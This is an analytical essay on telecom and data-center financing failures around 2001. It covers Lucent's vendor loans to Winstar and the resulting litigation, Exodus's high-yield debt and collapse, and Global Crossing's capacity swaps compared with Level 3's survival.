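Moody's put Winstar's debt at about $6.3 billion, according to CNNfn's *Winstar files bankruptcy* (2001), while the two experts at the later trial put its total liabilities in December 2000 at $4.3 billion and $4.8 billion. Preferred stock, which Asensio's *Winstar's debt collapse reflects its cash and operating crisis* (2001) put at $1.8 billion, may explain most of the difference.

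Asensio was a short seller, so it stood to gain if Winstar's shares fell. It estimated that Winstar owed over $540 million a year in interest and preferred dividends, against projected EBITDA of $30 million. The bond terms in Winstar's *Final Prospectus* (2000) support the general conclusion that Winstar's obligations far exceeded its projected earnings. Bonds paying 12.5% and 12.75% required about $145 million a year in cash, almost five times the projected EBITDA, before any interest on loans from banks or Lucent. Another issue, at 14.75%, would not begin paying cash interest until October 2005.

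### Lucent's two credit lines

In October 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, with no more than $500 million outstanding at a time, and took a claim on nearly all of Winstar's assets. In return Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges. These terms appear in the appeals court ruling in *In re Winstar Communications, Inc.* (Sloviter, 2009).

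Lucent had also agreed to build the network, but it lacked some of the necessary skills, so it hired Winstar's own subsidiary to do the work. Lucent lent money to Winstar, Winstar used it to pay Lucent, and Lucent paid the subsidiary, so Winstar was in effect borrowing from Lucent to pay its own staff. The subsidiary received about $325 million from Lucent between January 1999 and October 2000. Lucent could not count this as revenue because it did not control the work. Winstar could record the cost as capital spending instead of an immediate expense, which made its earnings look better.

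At first the loans worked as Lucent had hoped. In May 2000 a group of banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion, and Winstar used this and other funds to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it had borrowed from Lucent. Lucent could have stopped there. To keep a good customer, it opened a second $2 billion line, under which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time. The terms included:

- Lucent's security now covered mainly the equipment it had financed, because the banks had taken most of the other assets.
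- Winstar could not spend more than $1.3 billion a year on capital projects.
- If the loans passed $500 million, Lucent could issue a "refinancing notice", giving Winstar about 105 days to find other lenders or pay a higher interest rate.
- If the banks increased their loan, Winstar had to pass the extra money to Lucent.

Winstar did not have to begin repaying the loans until 2005, but the refinancing notice could shorten that time considerably.

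### Purchases at the end of the quarter

Winstar helped Lucent improve its quarterly results. Rosenthal found that Winstar's purchases of Lucent equipment in the last month of a quarter averaged eight times those in other months. Winstar bought much of this equipment without needing it, and some of it never left Lucent's warehouse.

The largest of these deals came in September 2000. A Lucent email on September 18 reported that Winstar's managers were "vehement that they are out of money" and already had $87 million of equipment in their warehouses, but proposed selling them another $50 million to $60 million. Three days later Lucent refused to pay a $65.5 million bill for the subsidiary's work. Winstar's president, Nathan Kantor, replied that this would affect Winstar's "ability to help you this quarter."

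By the end of the month they had a deal. Lucent accepted the bill, and Winstar committed to about $212 million of purchases, more than three times the amount of the bill. The purchases included $135 million of software, of which less than $20 million was of any value to Winstar. A Winstar executive testified that the price was "whatever Lucent needed for its revenue", and the sale provided 26% of Lucent's profit that quarter. Lucent also arranged postdated credits that would give Winstar the money to pay. It later reversed the revenue, reported the matter to the SEC and paid a fine.

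These purchases also took Winstar past its capital spending limit and raised its loans above $500 million. Lucent could now issue a refinancing notice because of equipment and software it had pressed Winstar to buy.

### From "funded into 2002" to Chapter 11

In October Lucent drafted the notice but did not send it. By early November Winstar owed Lucent $690 million. An internal memo pointed out that sending the notice would put pressure on Winstar to find money elsewhere, but that Winstar would probably have to disclose the notice, which could scare off the new investors it needed.

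On November 8 Winstar (2000) announced $1.02 billion of new financing and said it was fully funded into 2002, past the point of positive EBITDA. Little of this was cash that it could spend freely:

- Microsoft, Compaq and two private equity firms agreed to buy $270 million of convertible preferred stock.
- Siemens, a rival of Lucent, lent $200 million through the bank group. Winstar received the money on December 7 and paid $188.2 million to Lucent the same day, as its agreement required.
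- Most of the remaining $550 million was vendor financing from Cisco and Compaq for more equipment, and $250 million of the package was not yet available.

Winstar had less than $300 million of new cash for general use. In its forecast, the company also counted on the undrawn part of Lucent's credit line, although Lucent was already trying to reduce its lending.

In February 2001 an employee warned that Winstar would struggle to reach the end of March, when it expected $60 million from Lucent. Its real cash runway was a few weeks. According to Asensio, by March 16 Winstar's senior bonds were trading at 40 cents on the dollar and its bank loans in the low 70s.

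On March 27 Winstar asked Lucent to lend it $62 million for another quarter of its subsidiary's work. Lucent refused because there was no written order for the work, although it had paid similar bills without one for almost two years. Winstar put the missing payment at $90 million. Gregson (2001) wrote in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* that Winstar needed Lucent's money to pay back Lucent, among others. On April 16 Lucent declared Winstar in default. Winstar also missed about $75 million of interest, roughly the half-yearly payment due on its bonds. It filed for Chapter 11 on April 18 and sued Lucent for $10 billion. A Lucent spokesman told CNNfn that the suit was "absolutely frivolous".

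Winstar blamed its bankruptcy on Lucent's refusal to make the payment. The money might have delayed the filing, but it would not have covered the interest due two weeks later, and bond investors already expected heavy losses before Lucent refused.

In December 2001 the phone company IDT bought almost all of Winstar's assets for $42.5 million. By May 2000 Winstar had raised almost $1 billion from shareholders, $1.6 billion in public debt and $1.15 billion from banks, so the sale brought in about 1 cent for each dollar raised. IDT seems to have got a bargain, because a valuation prepared for it put the assets at $630 million. Even at that price, the assets would have covered only 13% of Winstar's $4.8 billion of liabilities.

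### What the courts decided

Winstar never emerged from bankruptcy. In January 2002 the court converted its case to Chapter 7, under which a trustee sells a company's remaining assets and pays its creditors. The trustee, Christine Shubert, took over the lawsuit against Lucent and won on all three of her claims in 2005. In 2009 the Third Circuit upheld most of the decision.

The largest claim concerned the $188.2 million that Winstar had paid Lucent on December 7, 2000. American law lets a trustee recover some payments made shortly before a bankruptcy, because they favor one creditor over the rest. The usual limit is 90 days, and Winstar made this payment 132 days before the filing. The limit is a year if the creditor was an "insider", so the case depended on whether a supplier could count as one.

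Lucent argued that an insider must have actual control over a company's daily operations. It said that it had merely bargained hard, that Winstar had won concessions too, and that Winstar's managers had thought it worthwhile to keep their main supplier happy. There was some truth in this. Winstar had wanted the circular payments for its own accounts, and Rosenthal called some of Winstar's conduct "no less questionable" than Lucent's.

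Sloviter, writing for the appeals court, accepted that these facts might suggest Lucent lacked actual control of Winstar, but held that a lender can be an insider without it. A close relationship was enough if the two companies did not deal with each other as independent parties. A lender does not become an insider merely by using its position to get its own loan repaid, but Lucent had gone further by making Winstar buy things it did not need.

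The court ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million. It also held that Lucent had broken its contract with Winstar's subsidiary by refusing the last payment, so Lucent owed about $56 million more after an agreed deduction. The trustee did not claim that Lucent had broken the credit agreement, so the ruling does not mean a supplier must keep lending to a failing customer.

Rosenthal also placed Lucent's claims behind those of the other creditors and of the investors who had bought the $270 million of preferred stock. Lucent had delayed the refinancing notice until Siemens and those investors had put in their money, and he found that by then Winstar was insolvent by about $1.6 billion. The appeals court kept Lucent behind the creditors but ruled that a court could not legally place it behind shareholders.

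Lucent's claims against Winstar came to roughly $900 million. About $21 million of these were secured and went to the trustee, and Lucent was unlikely to recover anything on the rest. The court awards brought the total to about $1.1 billion. Lucent probably lost less than that in cash, because some of the $900 million was its profit margin on equipment it had sold to Winstar.

### Lucent's attempts to sell its loans

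Lucent had wanted to get rid of its Winstar loans for some time. In June 1999 it worried about having to sell them at a steep discount, because banks disliked lending for the subsidiary's services. By early 2000 it had an executive whose job was to move customer loans off its books. In September 2000 its managers took senior officers of the Bank of New York to lunch, hoping the bank would buy the Winstar debt. The financial market collapsed the same day, and the bank did not buy the debt.

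In April 2001 Lucent and TeleCorp PCS, a mobile phone company, tried to sell investors $425 million of vendor financing debt. GlobalCapital's *No Rally In Sight For Downtrodden Telecom Sector* reports that they could not sell it, although many in the market considered its 17% yield attractive. At least one fund manager, Jerry Paul of Invesco, had planned to buy. Lucent said it would try again when conditions allowed. The difficulty of selling vendor debt extended beyond Winstar's.

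Glenn Reynolds of the research firm CreditSights told GlobalCapital that equipment suppliers had become the telecom companies' lenders of last resort and were pulling back because of their own problems. He expected large equipment makers such as Nortel and Cisco to take losses on customers who could not pay, and then to cancel more credit lines as borrowers broke their covenants.

### The case for supplier loans

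Supplier loans had advantages. Besides having the protection of its profit margin, a supplier knows what its equipment is worth and may be able to take it back and resell it. Its loans can also fund a new company during construction, until a bank is ready to lend. Lucent's first credit line to Winstar did this, and Winstar repaid it.

The resale argument is weaker in a slump, when a supplier's other customers are also cutting back. On March 31, 2001, Winstar had about $244 million of Lucent equipment in warehouses. It had never been installed and should have been easy to reuse, but in December it sold for about a penny on the dollar.

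Lucent did benefit from knowing its customer. It understood Winstar's position better than the stock market did and got $188.2 million out four months before the bankruptcy. But it gained at the expense of other investors, who were putting money in at the time. That was part of the reason the courts ordered Lucent to return the money.

Supplier loans were also a minority of the debt. Lucent's loans of about $700 million made up about 15% of Winstar's liabilities, and the weaker telecom companies as a group had raised roughly half of their money from bonds. Most of the money Winstar's creditors lost had therefore come from bondholders and banks, who had relied on the same forecasts but earned nothing from equipment sales.

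## Exodus, a data center company funded by high-yield bonds

Exodus Communications raised most of its money from bond investors, not suppliers. It provided hosting, renting space in its data centers to other companies for the servers that ran their websites. Because it had buildings and about 4,500 customers, even investors who avoided internet retailers considered it safe. Exodus filed for Chapter 11 in September 2001 with about $3 billion of debt, and its senior bondholders recovered about 18 cents on the dollar.

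### Borrowing to build

Exodus opened its first data center in August 1996. By the end of 1999 it had 17 in the United States and one each in London and Tokyo. A new center took at least six months to plan and build and then lost money for more than a year, according to Exodus Communications' *Selected Consolidated Financial Data*, so the faster the company grew, the more cash it needed. These were its main bond issues up to the end of 2000:

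| Issued | Type | Amount | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 and June 1999 | Senior | $275 million | 11.25% | 2008 |
| March 1999 | Convertible | $250 million | 5% | 2006 |
| December 1999 | Senior | $375 million and €125 million | 10.75% | 2009 |
| December 1999 | Convertible | $500 million | 4.75% | 2008 |
| July 2000 | Senior | $1,000 million | 11.625% | 2010 |
| July 2000 | Senior | €200 million | 11.375% | 2008 |

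Exodus Communications' *Exchange and Registration Rights Agreement* (2000) covers the dollar notes of July 2000. The company signed a similar agreement for the euro notes on the same day.

The convertible notes were subordinated, like those of eToys, and paid less than half as much interest as the senior notes. In March 2000 holders exchanged about $178 million of the 2006 notes for shares. Early in 2001 Exodus sold another convertible issue, paying 5.25% and due in February 2008. It also had a $750 million bank credit line that ran until 2005, according to GlobalCapital's *Exodus Trades Down After CFO Departs*. Unlike the bonds, the credit line was secured by the company's assets.

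Leases and equipment loans added to the fixed payments. At the end of 1999, Exodus had committed to pay $389 million in rent under leases it could not cancel, some of it due as late as 2012. It had committed another $58 million to capital leases, which work much like loans to buy equipment. It had also agreed to buy up to $105 million of fiber capacity and maintenance from Global Crossing, a network company, over about 25 years.

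At the end of 1999, Exodus had about $1.6 billion of debt and only $17.6 million of book equity, a ratio of about 90 to 1. Its debt looked modest compared with the market value of its shares, which was more than $30 billion in 2000, according to InternetNews' *The Fall Of Exodus*. Even $3 billion of debt would have been less than a tenth of that. Exodus used its highly valued shares to buy GlobalCenter, a rival hosting company, for $6.5 billion. The purchase took no cash, but Exodus still had to pay for rent, power and staff at the additional data centers.

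### Sales grew, but interest grew faster

| $ million | 1999 | 2000 | First half of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 242 | 818 | about 660 |
| EBITDA | −45 | about 45 | 9 |
| Interest | 49 | about 180 | about 125 |
| Interest coverage | below 0 | about 0.25 | about 0.07 |

The 2000 revenue comes from *Exodus Communications Inc*, and the 2001 figure combines first-quarter sales with the company's second-quarter forecast. The 2000 EBITDA figure assumes that third-quarter EBITDA was midway between those of the second and fourth quarters. The interest figures for 2000 and 2001 add up the payments due on the bonds listed above, converting euros at about 87 US cents each. They leave out the bank loan, the leases and the 2001 convertible, so actual interest coverage was even lower.

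Exodus had positive EBITDA by the second quarter of 2000, but its EBITDA never came close to covering its interest. It also had to fund capital spending, which was $283 million in 1999 and much higher by 2001. *An Exodus of Confidence* (2001) reported that in June 2001 Exodus planned to cut capital spending in 2002 to less than a quarter of the 2001 level. InformationWeek's *Exodus Communications* put the 2002 budget at around $200 million, so Exodus must have expected to spend more than $800 million in 2001.

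In 2000 Exodus had hired staff and added space for revenue of more than $2 billion a year. By June 2001 it expected revenue of no more than $315 million for the quarter, an annual rate of less than $1.3 billion. Analysts estimated that customers were using half of its capacity or less.

### When the tenants ran out of money

Exodus's customers typically signed contracts with a minimum term of one year and paid monthly. Its bonds and many of its leases ran for seven years or more. Even if every customer had honored its contract, Exodus would have had to renew or replace nearly all of those contracts several times before it repaid the bonds.

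Many customers could not honor their contracts. In its 1999 accounts, Exodus warned that many were young companies that might have negative cash flow, and that it might struggle to collect what they owed. Like the internet retailers, these customers depended on investors' money. If such a customer signed a one-year contract at $1 million a month but had only five months of cash, Exodus would receive $5 million, and the other $7 million would become an unsecured claim against a bankrupt company. If Exodus recovered 10 cents on the dollar, as eToys's ordinary creditors could expect, it would get another $0.7 million. It might find a new tenant, but the new tenant would pay less because other failed companies would be vacating space at the same time.

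Having 4,500 customers protected Exodus if any one of them failed, but not if a shortage of money affected hundreds at once. Exodus's bondholders were indirectly lending to its dot-com customers, whose finances they had not necessarily studied. Lenders to AI data centers similarly have to consider whether the tenants can pay.

Exodus's chief executive, Ellen Hancock, blamed the economy and customers' financial difficulties for the "vast majority" of customer losses in the second quarter of 2001, Tech Monitor reported. Exodus signed 264 new customers that quarter but expected revenue to fall about 10% from the first quarter's $348.7 million, a figure given in E-Commerce Times' *Exodus Down on Job Cuts*. By July, according to eWeek's *Web Hoster Exodus At a Crossroads* (2001), dot-com customers had "all but disappeared from data centers". That was an exaggeration for Exodus, which still had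 hundreds of millions of dollars in quarterly sales.

EBITDA fell much less, from $5.5 million to $3.2 million, so Exodus must have cut its operating costs by roughly $30 million, almost as much as it lost in sales. But it still owed bondholders about $62 million a quarter. With costs at the second-quarter level of about $312 million, it needed sales of about $374 million to cover those payments, 19% more than it forecast. Raising the use of its data centers from 50% to 60% would have been enough in theory, but new customers would have brought some extra costs, and prices were dropping because the whole industry had too much space.

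### A bank loan that provided little cash

In May 2001 Exodus told shareholders that it had about $1.1 billion in the bank. In June it said it expected to have only $200 million by the end of the year. Some of the money had never been freely available, according to *An Exodus of Confidence*. Exodus had borrowed $150 million from its banks, but a covenant required it to keep $100 million in cash, so the loan gave it only $50 million to spend. Dick Stoltz, the acting chief financial officer, called this "substantially restricting", and Exodus decided to repay the loan early.

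Exodus had little choice but to repay its banks. Under Exodus Communications' *Waiver and Amendment* (2001), they agreed to overlook any default only until the end of July 2, and only if Exodus repaid them in full that afternoon. They had already granted a waiver in April. Exodus also gave up the unused part of its credit line, as much as $600 million, although a company in default could hardly have drawn on it.

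Exodus's quarterly accounts showed $616.8 million in cash on June 30, but the company repaid its banks $150 million two days later, leaving about $467 million. The banks had lent against collateral and were repaid in full 86 days before the bankruptcy. Unlike Winstar's payment to Lucent, this one fell within the usual 90-day limit for recovery, but a fully secured lender can generally keep such a payment because it would have been repaid anyway.

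### Costs that Exodus could and could not cut

| Cost | Scope for cuts in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Interest, about $246 million a year on the bonds listed above | Almost none without the bondholders' agreement or a bankruptcy |
| Rent and long-term network contracts | Small, because leaving early usually meant paying the landlord or supplier |
| Power and cooling | Some, but a half-empty data center still needs both |
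| Staff | Considerable; Exodus announced that it would cut about 15% of its 4,500 jobs |
| New data centers | Large, once work already under way was complete |

InformationWeek's columnist, the fund manager William Schaff, estimated that Exodus would use about $225 million of cash a quarter, including $50 million of capital spending. That gives these runways from the middle of 2001:

| | With capital spending | Without capital spending |
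|---|---|---|
| Cash reported on June 30 ($617 million) | 8 months | 11 months |
| Cash after repaying the banks ($467 million) | 6 months | 8 months |

Stopping all construction would have extended Exodus's cash runway only from early January 2002 to about the beginning of March. Stopping a year earlier might have saved the company, but by mid-2001 Exodus had already built the data centers and owed money for them.

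The estimated burn was also much higher than interest and capital spending, which came to about $112 million a quarter. Restructuring probably explains part of the difference. Exodus recorded $318.3 million of restructuring charges in the second quarter, mostly for getting rid of surplus offices and other facilities. EBITDA excluded those charges, but Exodus would still have to pay its landlords in cash.

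In August, Exodus said that its $600 million would last until the third quarter of 2002, according to WHTop's *Exodus Retirements Prompts Doubts Over Company Future* (2001). To last that long on the $467 million it had left after paying the banks, it could burn no more than about $117 million a quarter, roughly half of Schaff's estimate. It could also raise money by selling buildings or equipment and renting them back. It had recently raised $115 million this way and might raise another $500 million, but each sale added to its rent.

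Exodus expected its cuts to save over $250 million a year, about as much as the interest on the listed bonds. If all the savings had come from operating costs and sales had stayed at the second-quarter level, interest coverage would have risen to about 1.1. That would have left almost nothing for the $200 million of capital spending planned for 2002, so Exodus also needed more sales. Its customers were still running out of money, but it forecast 2002 revenue of $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion, at least 27% above the rate at the time.

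### The last weeks

In August Exodus began exchanging debt for shares. Under Exodus Communications' *Equity-For-Debt Exchange Agreement* (2001), one investor gave up $50 million of the 5.25% convertible notes for 7.8 million shares. Even at the June share price of $2.11, those shares were worth only about $16 million, so the investor must have expected the notes to repay very little. The deal cut Exodus's annual interest bill by $2.6 million, or about 1%.

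Exodus still had cash when it filed for Chapter 11 on September 26, about $250 million if Schaff's burn rate was right. eWeek had reported that its next debt payment was not due until December 15, and none of its bonds matured before 2006. By filing early, Exodus could run the business with cash that would otherwise have gone to bondholders. GE Capital agreed to lend it up to $200 million more during the bankruptcy, according to Exodus Communications' *Form 8-K* (2001).

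In the same filing, William Krause, who had replaced Hancock that month, said Exodus had "sacrificed profitability in exchange for growth and market share". Cary Robinson, an analyst who had not expected a bankruptcy, now told eWeek that the company had borrowed because it expected internet demand to grow, and that this growth had then stopped.

Bankruptcy was especially dangerous for a hosting company, because customers could not risk their websites going offline. eWeek's *Exodus Pins Future Health on Fresh New Face* reported Qwest's claim that at least five large Exodus customers had signed with it. Qwest, a phone company with its own data centers, had an interest in publicizing these defections, but Exodus itself admitted that many customers were making contingency plans.

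### The sale and what creditors recovered

On November 30 the British phone company Cable & Wireless agreed to buy most of Exodus's business, including 30 of its 42 data centers. It would pay $575 million in cash and take over about $180 million of debt, according to *Cable & Wireless To Acquire Exodus* (Carolan, 2001). Cable & Wireless put the cost at $850 million because it counted every liability, IT World Canada reported. Telecompaper's *Cable & Wireless completes acquisition of Exodus* put the final value at about $750 million, or about a quarter of Exodus's debt.

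| Claim | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Bank loan | 100, before the bankruptcy |
| Senior notes | About 18 by November 2005 |
| Convertible notes | About 0.5 in July 2002 |
| Shares | Nothing |

Senior noteholders waited years for part of their money. For each $1,000 of the 10.75% notes, they had received $162 by March 2003, according to Nasdaq's *Uniform Practice Advisory* (2003). They later received another $21, according to Nasdaq's notices of August 2004, December 2004 and November 2005, for a total of $183. At that rate, holders of the $1.65 billion of senior notes issued in dollars recovered about $300 million. The convertible noteholders, who ranked below them, received about $5 per $1,000 in July 2002, according to Nasdaq's *Uniform Practice Advisory* (2002).

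Competitors concluded that hosting companies should avoid debt. eWeek reported that Antonio Salerno, who ran the debt-free hosting company Conxion, had told the magazine Interactive Week that some rivals criticized Conxion for borrowing too little, "but those companies are in Chapter 11." Debt did make Exodus's position worse. Without the interest on the listed bonds or any capital spending, Schaff's burn rate would have fallen to about $113 million a quarter, and $467 million would have lasted just over a year.

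But Exodus would still have been losing cash. Cable & Wireless bought the data centers cheaply and without the bonds, yet expected to spend another £175 million before they broke even, according to The Irish Times' *Cable & Wireless buys Exodus in £696m*. By 2003 its American business, which included former Exodus companies, was in bankruptcy, and Cable & Wireless USA had an offer of between $50 million and about $125 million for nearly all its assets. That business also included Cable & Wireless's own US operations, so Exodus may not have been the main cause of its failure. Still, the new owner's losses make it hard to argue that Exodus needed only more patient lenders.

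## Global Crossing failed and Level 3 survived with similar businesses

Exodus had agreed to buy much of its network capacity from Global Crossing, which was building a fiber-optic network that reached 27 countries. Global Crossing filed for Chapter 11 on January 28, 2002, four months after Exodus did. Level 3 Communications, a Colorado company with a similar network in the United States and Europe, owed almost exactly as much as Global Crossing did at the end of 2000 but never went bankrupt.

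### Similar debts, different cash

Global Crossing's and Level 3's networks had each cost about $11 billion to $12 billion by 2001. The Global Crossing figures below come from its *Form 10-Q* (2001) and end in mid-2001, because the company went bankrupt before its annual accounts were due. The Level 3 figures come from Level 3 Communications' *Form 10-K*.

| $ billion | Global Crossing, 2000 | Global Crossing, mid-2001 | Level 3, 2000 | Level 3, 2001 |
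|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 7.3 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Cash and marketable securities | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Interest paid | 0.27 (first half) | 0.32 (first half) | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Capital spending | 1.7 (first half) | 2.3 (first half) | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Book equity | 11.7 | 8.8 | 4.5 | −0.1 |

At the end of 2000, Global Crossing's debt was 62% of its book equity and Level 3's was 161%, which made Global Crossing look much safer. But Global Crossing had bought several companies at boom prices, mostly with its own shares, and $10.5 billion of its assets were goodwill and other intangibles. Without those, its equity was only $1.2 billion, and its debt was six times that. It had also issued $3.2 billion of preferred stock, which cost $117 million in dividends in the first half of 2001.

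Level 3's clear advantage was cash. At the end of 2000, it held 55 cents in cash for every dollar of debt, while Global Crossing held 20 cents.

Repayment dates differed less. At the end of 2000 Global Crossing owed a $1 billion short-term loan, to be repaid when it sold its local telephone business, and Level 3 had only $7 million due within a year. In January 2001 Global Crossing (2001) announced $1 billion of new notes due in 2007, which would replace bank loans. After the phone business was sold in June, the two schedules looked like this:

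| Principal due, $ million | Global Crossing, from June 30, 2001 | Level 3, from December 31, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2001 | 148 | – |
| 2002 | 99 | 7 |
| 2003 | 107 | 125 |
| 2004 | 439 | 154 |
| 2005 | 384 | 121 |
| 2006 and later | 5,050 | 5,809 |

Level 3's repayment dates were somewhat later, but neither company had a large repayment due before 2004. Global Crossing went bankrupt in a year when less than $100 million of its principal was scheduled to come due.

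### Why there was too much fiber

Both companies had built for a volume of traffic that never arrived. Scott Cleland, who ran an investment research firm, told Congress that from 1997 to 2001 almost everyone in the industry repeated that data traffic was doubling every three to four months, which means growing 8 to 16 times a year. *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy* (Cleland, 2002) puts the true rate closer to two or three times a year.

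After two years, the popular forecast implies 64 to 256 times the original traffic, while the actual rate implies 4 to 9 times. Even a company that built for 64 times the traffic and got 9 times would have had about seven times the capacity it needed. Cleland's firm competed with the investment banks in selling research, so he had a reason to blame their analysts for the error, but his firm had published its doubts in February 2001, using data from AT&T Labs.

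Companies would have built some excess capacity even with a correct forecast of total traffic, because many of them were building for the same customers. If six companies each expect to win a third of the traffic, together they build twice what the market needs.

Equipment makers were meanwhile raising the capacity of each fiber. The main technique, wavelength-division multiplexing, sends many colors of light down one strand, each carrying its own stream of data. Going from one stream of 2.5 gigabits per second to 80 streams of 10 gigabits per second multiplies a strand's capacity by 320 without laying new cable. The owner of a half-empty cable could add capacity for little more than the cost of the equipment at each end. In a slump, the owner had reason to accept almost any price above that cost.

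Level 3 had planned for falling prices. It buried spare conduits, the pipes that hold the cables, so that it could install better fiber later. It argued that cheaper bandwidth would create so much new demand that revenue would still grow. Revenue is price multiplied by traffic, so if prices halve every year, traffic has to double for revenue to stay the same. If traffic had grown 8 to 16 times a year, revenue would have grown four to eight times a year, but at Cleland's actual rates it would have grown by 0% to 50%.

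By mid-2001 companies around the world had 20.1 million miles of fiber for sale, but only 5% of it was in use a year later, according to *The telecoms disaster* (Prins, 2002). Level 3 had hoped to sell its spare conduits to other carriers but had sold only one in North America. At the end of 2001 it wrote down its assets by $3.2 billion, including $1.6 billion for space in its equipment buildings, $1.2 billion for the conduits and $320 million for transatlantic cables, whose cost it did not expect to recover at the prices of the time.

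Resale prices were worse. Caslon's *telecommunications* reports that a transatlantic cable 360networks built for $850 million sold for $18 million, about 2% of its cost. It also cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold over $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004.

### What one contract was worth

When Global Crossing agreed to sell its hosting business, GlobalCenter, to Exodus, it also became Exodus's main supplier of bandwidth for ten years. Global Crossing (2000) estimated that the contract was worth more than $4 billion, an average of $400 million a year. According to Global Crossing's *Form 10-K* (2003), Exodus had promised to buy at least half of its future capacity outside Asia from Global Crossing, so Global Crossing would earn less if Exodus needed less capacity or paid less for it.

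The table assumes that Exodus paid market prices and that its traffic did not grow. Global Crossing's interest is calculated at the rate the company paid in the first half of 2001.

| $ million per year | Revenue from Exodus | Global Crossing's interest |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 2000 | 400 | 646 |
| Bandwidth prices halve | 200 | 646 |
| Prices halve again | 100 | 646 |
| Exodus goes bankrupt | 0 | 646 |

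Growth in Exodus's traffic could have made up for the lower prices, but Exodus's customers were going out of business. Exodus's own bankruptcy then ended the contract. It also exposed Global Crossing to some of Exodus's costs, because Global Crossing had guaranteed GlobalCenter leases that averaged about $70 million a year. Global Crossing expected to settle these for much less.

The Exodus shares that Global Crossing received for GlobalCenter were worth $1.9 billion when the sale closed in January 2001 and $223 million at the end of June. Global Crossing wrote them off after September. Its other big sale was for cash, which kept the company operating for the rest of the year.

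### Selling capacity in advance, and swapping it

Network companies often sold other carriers the right to use a fiber, or part of a cable, for 10 to 20 years and collected most of the price at the start. Until mid-1999, the seller could often report the whole sum as revenue at once. New accounting rules then required sellers to spread the revenue from most such sales over the life of the contract, so a 20-year contract for $100 million added only $5 million a year to revenue.

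The companies objected, fairly, that this hid money they had received. They began to publish their own measures, which added the lump sums back. Level 3's EBITDA for 2001 was minus $300 million, but its "Adjusted EBITDA" was $659 million. The adjusted figure reflects the cash that came in that year reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether a company can pay its interest in later years, because the company has already spent the customer's money and has to maintain the cable for another two decades.

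The measure was also easy to inflate. Suppose two carriers sell each other $100 million of capacity. Neither gains any cash, but each reports $100 million more in adjusted EBITDA, because it adds the $100 million it receives and treats the $100 million it pays as capital spending, which EBITDA leaves out.

Global Crossing did a great deal of business with carriers from which it was also buying. These are its figures for the first half of 2001:

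| | $ million |
|---|---|
| EBITDA without the lump sums | −169 |
| Lump sums received for capacity | 1,082 |
| "Recurring Adjusted EBITDA" | 913 |
| Part of the 913 that came from carriers it had promised to buy from | 720 |
| What it had promised to spend with those carriers | 983 |

By Global Crossing's own measure, its earnings were 2.8 times the $323 million of interest it paid. Without the $720 million, they were 0.6 times the interest. The company had also promised these carriers $263 million more than it had received from them, although part of that was for a Caribbean cable it might not build.

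Global Crossing said that the covenants in its main loan agreements used the same definition of adjusted EBITDA. Swaps therefore counted as earnings under the covenants, so the company could stay within its limits without improving its cash position. But it had to keep finding carriers willing to trade. Once they began to run out of money or stopped buying, its adjusted EBITDA would fall sharply and the banks could intervene.

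Level 3 did much less of this. It reported seven exchanges of capacity or services in 2001, worth $24 million in total, or less than 2% of its communications revenue.

### Global Crossing runs out of time

In June 2001 Global Crossing sold its local telephone business, with about 1.1 million lines, to Citizens Communications for $3.4 billion in cash. It had agreed to lower the price by $150 million and give Citizens a $100 million credit for future services, partly in return for closing the sale earlier. The business had been profitable before interest and tax, so Global Crossing lost a steady source of earnings by selling it.

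Global Crossing used $2.5 billion of the proceeds to repay the short-term loan and reduce its bank borrowing. It said it was trying to "minimize idle cash balances", which saved interest. The repayments left it with $1.9 billion of cash and about $1.7 billion that it could borrow again from its banks, as long as it met its covenants.

The company still planned to spend up to $2.2 billion on its network in the second half of the year. Adding interest, preferred dividends and operating losses at first-half rates, and the $148 million of principal due, gives these runways from the end of June:

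| | Cash only | Cash and unused bank credit |
|---|---|---|
| No more lump sums from capacity sales | 4 months | 7 months |
| Lump sums at the first-half rate | 6 months | 12 months |

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy after seven months. One of the four estimates came close to this, but partly by luck, since the company had by then cut more than 2,000 jobs and sold another business, IPC Trading Systems, for $360 million. Even on the most favorable assumptions, it had about a year to find new money at a time when almost no one was lending to telecom companies.

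Most accounts put Global Crossing's debt at the time of the filing at $12.4 billion, but that figure almost certainly includes more than borrowed money. In mid-2001 the company had total liabilities of $13.9 billion, of which it had borrowed only $6.2 billion. Much of the rest was lump sums customers had paid for capacity it had yet to provide, unpaid construction bills and other liabilities. CRN's *Global Crossing Files Bankruptcy, Gets Investment* gives $12.4 billion as the assets and $22.4 billion as the liabilities, but the two figures seem to be swapped.

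Under the plan announced with the filing, shareholders would get nothing, and creditors would get some cash, new debt and part of the new company. Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, first offered $750 million for control. The price fell during 2002, Hutchison later withdrew, and the Singapore company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the shares. That price valued all the shares at about $400 million, or roughly 3% of the $11.8 billion book value of Global Crossing's property and equipment. This comparison slightly overstates the loss, because the creditors kept the other 38.5% as well as their cash and new notes. Still, the buyer got control of a working global network for less than Global Crossing had paid in interest in six months.

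### The accounting case

Global Crossing's swaps in 2001 mainly inflated the adjusted figures that it promoted to investors and used for its covenants. It reported $18 million of immediate revenue from such long-term sales in the first half of the year, compared with $266 million a year earlier, because the new rules made it spread the rest over time. The other carriers paid cash, though Global Crossing had promised to pay them at least as much back. Critics described the swaps as a fraud. An account by Prins, a former investment banker, is only partly right for Global Crossing in 2001. It says that carriers without paying customers traded bandwidth with each other and booked the deals as revenue although no cash changed hands.

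Global Crossing also said it needed the capacity it was buying to extend its network into cities, avoid new construction and provide backup routes. In August 2001, it disclosed both the $720 million and its own commitments in a note to its quarterly accounts, so a careful reader could have calculated the 0.6 coverage ratio five months before the bankruptcy.

Global Crossing later restated its accounts for 2000 and the first three quarters of 2001. In April 2005 the SEC settled with the company and three former executives, after finding that the company had not properly disclosed how much its results depended on these exchanges. The executives each paid $100,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not accuse them of fraud, and it took no action against the chairman, Gary Winnick. The outcome was much milder than at WorldCom, where executives went to prison for hiding billions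 of dollars of expenses.

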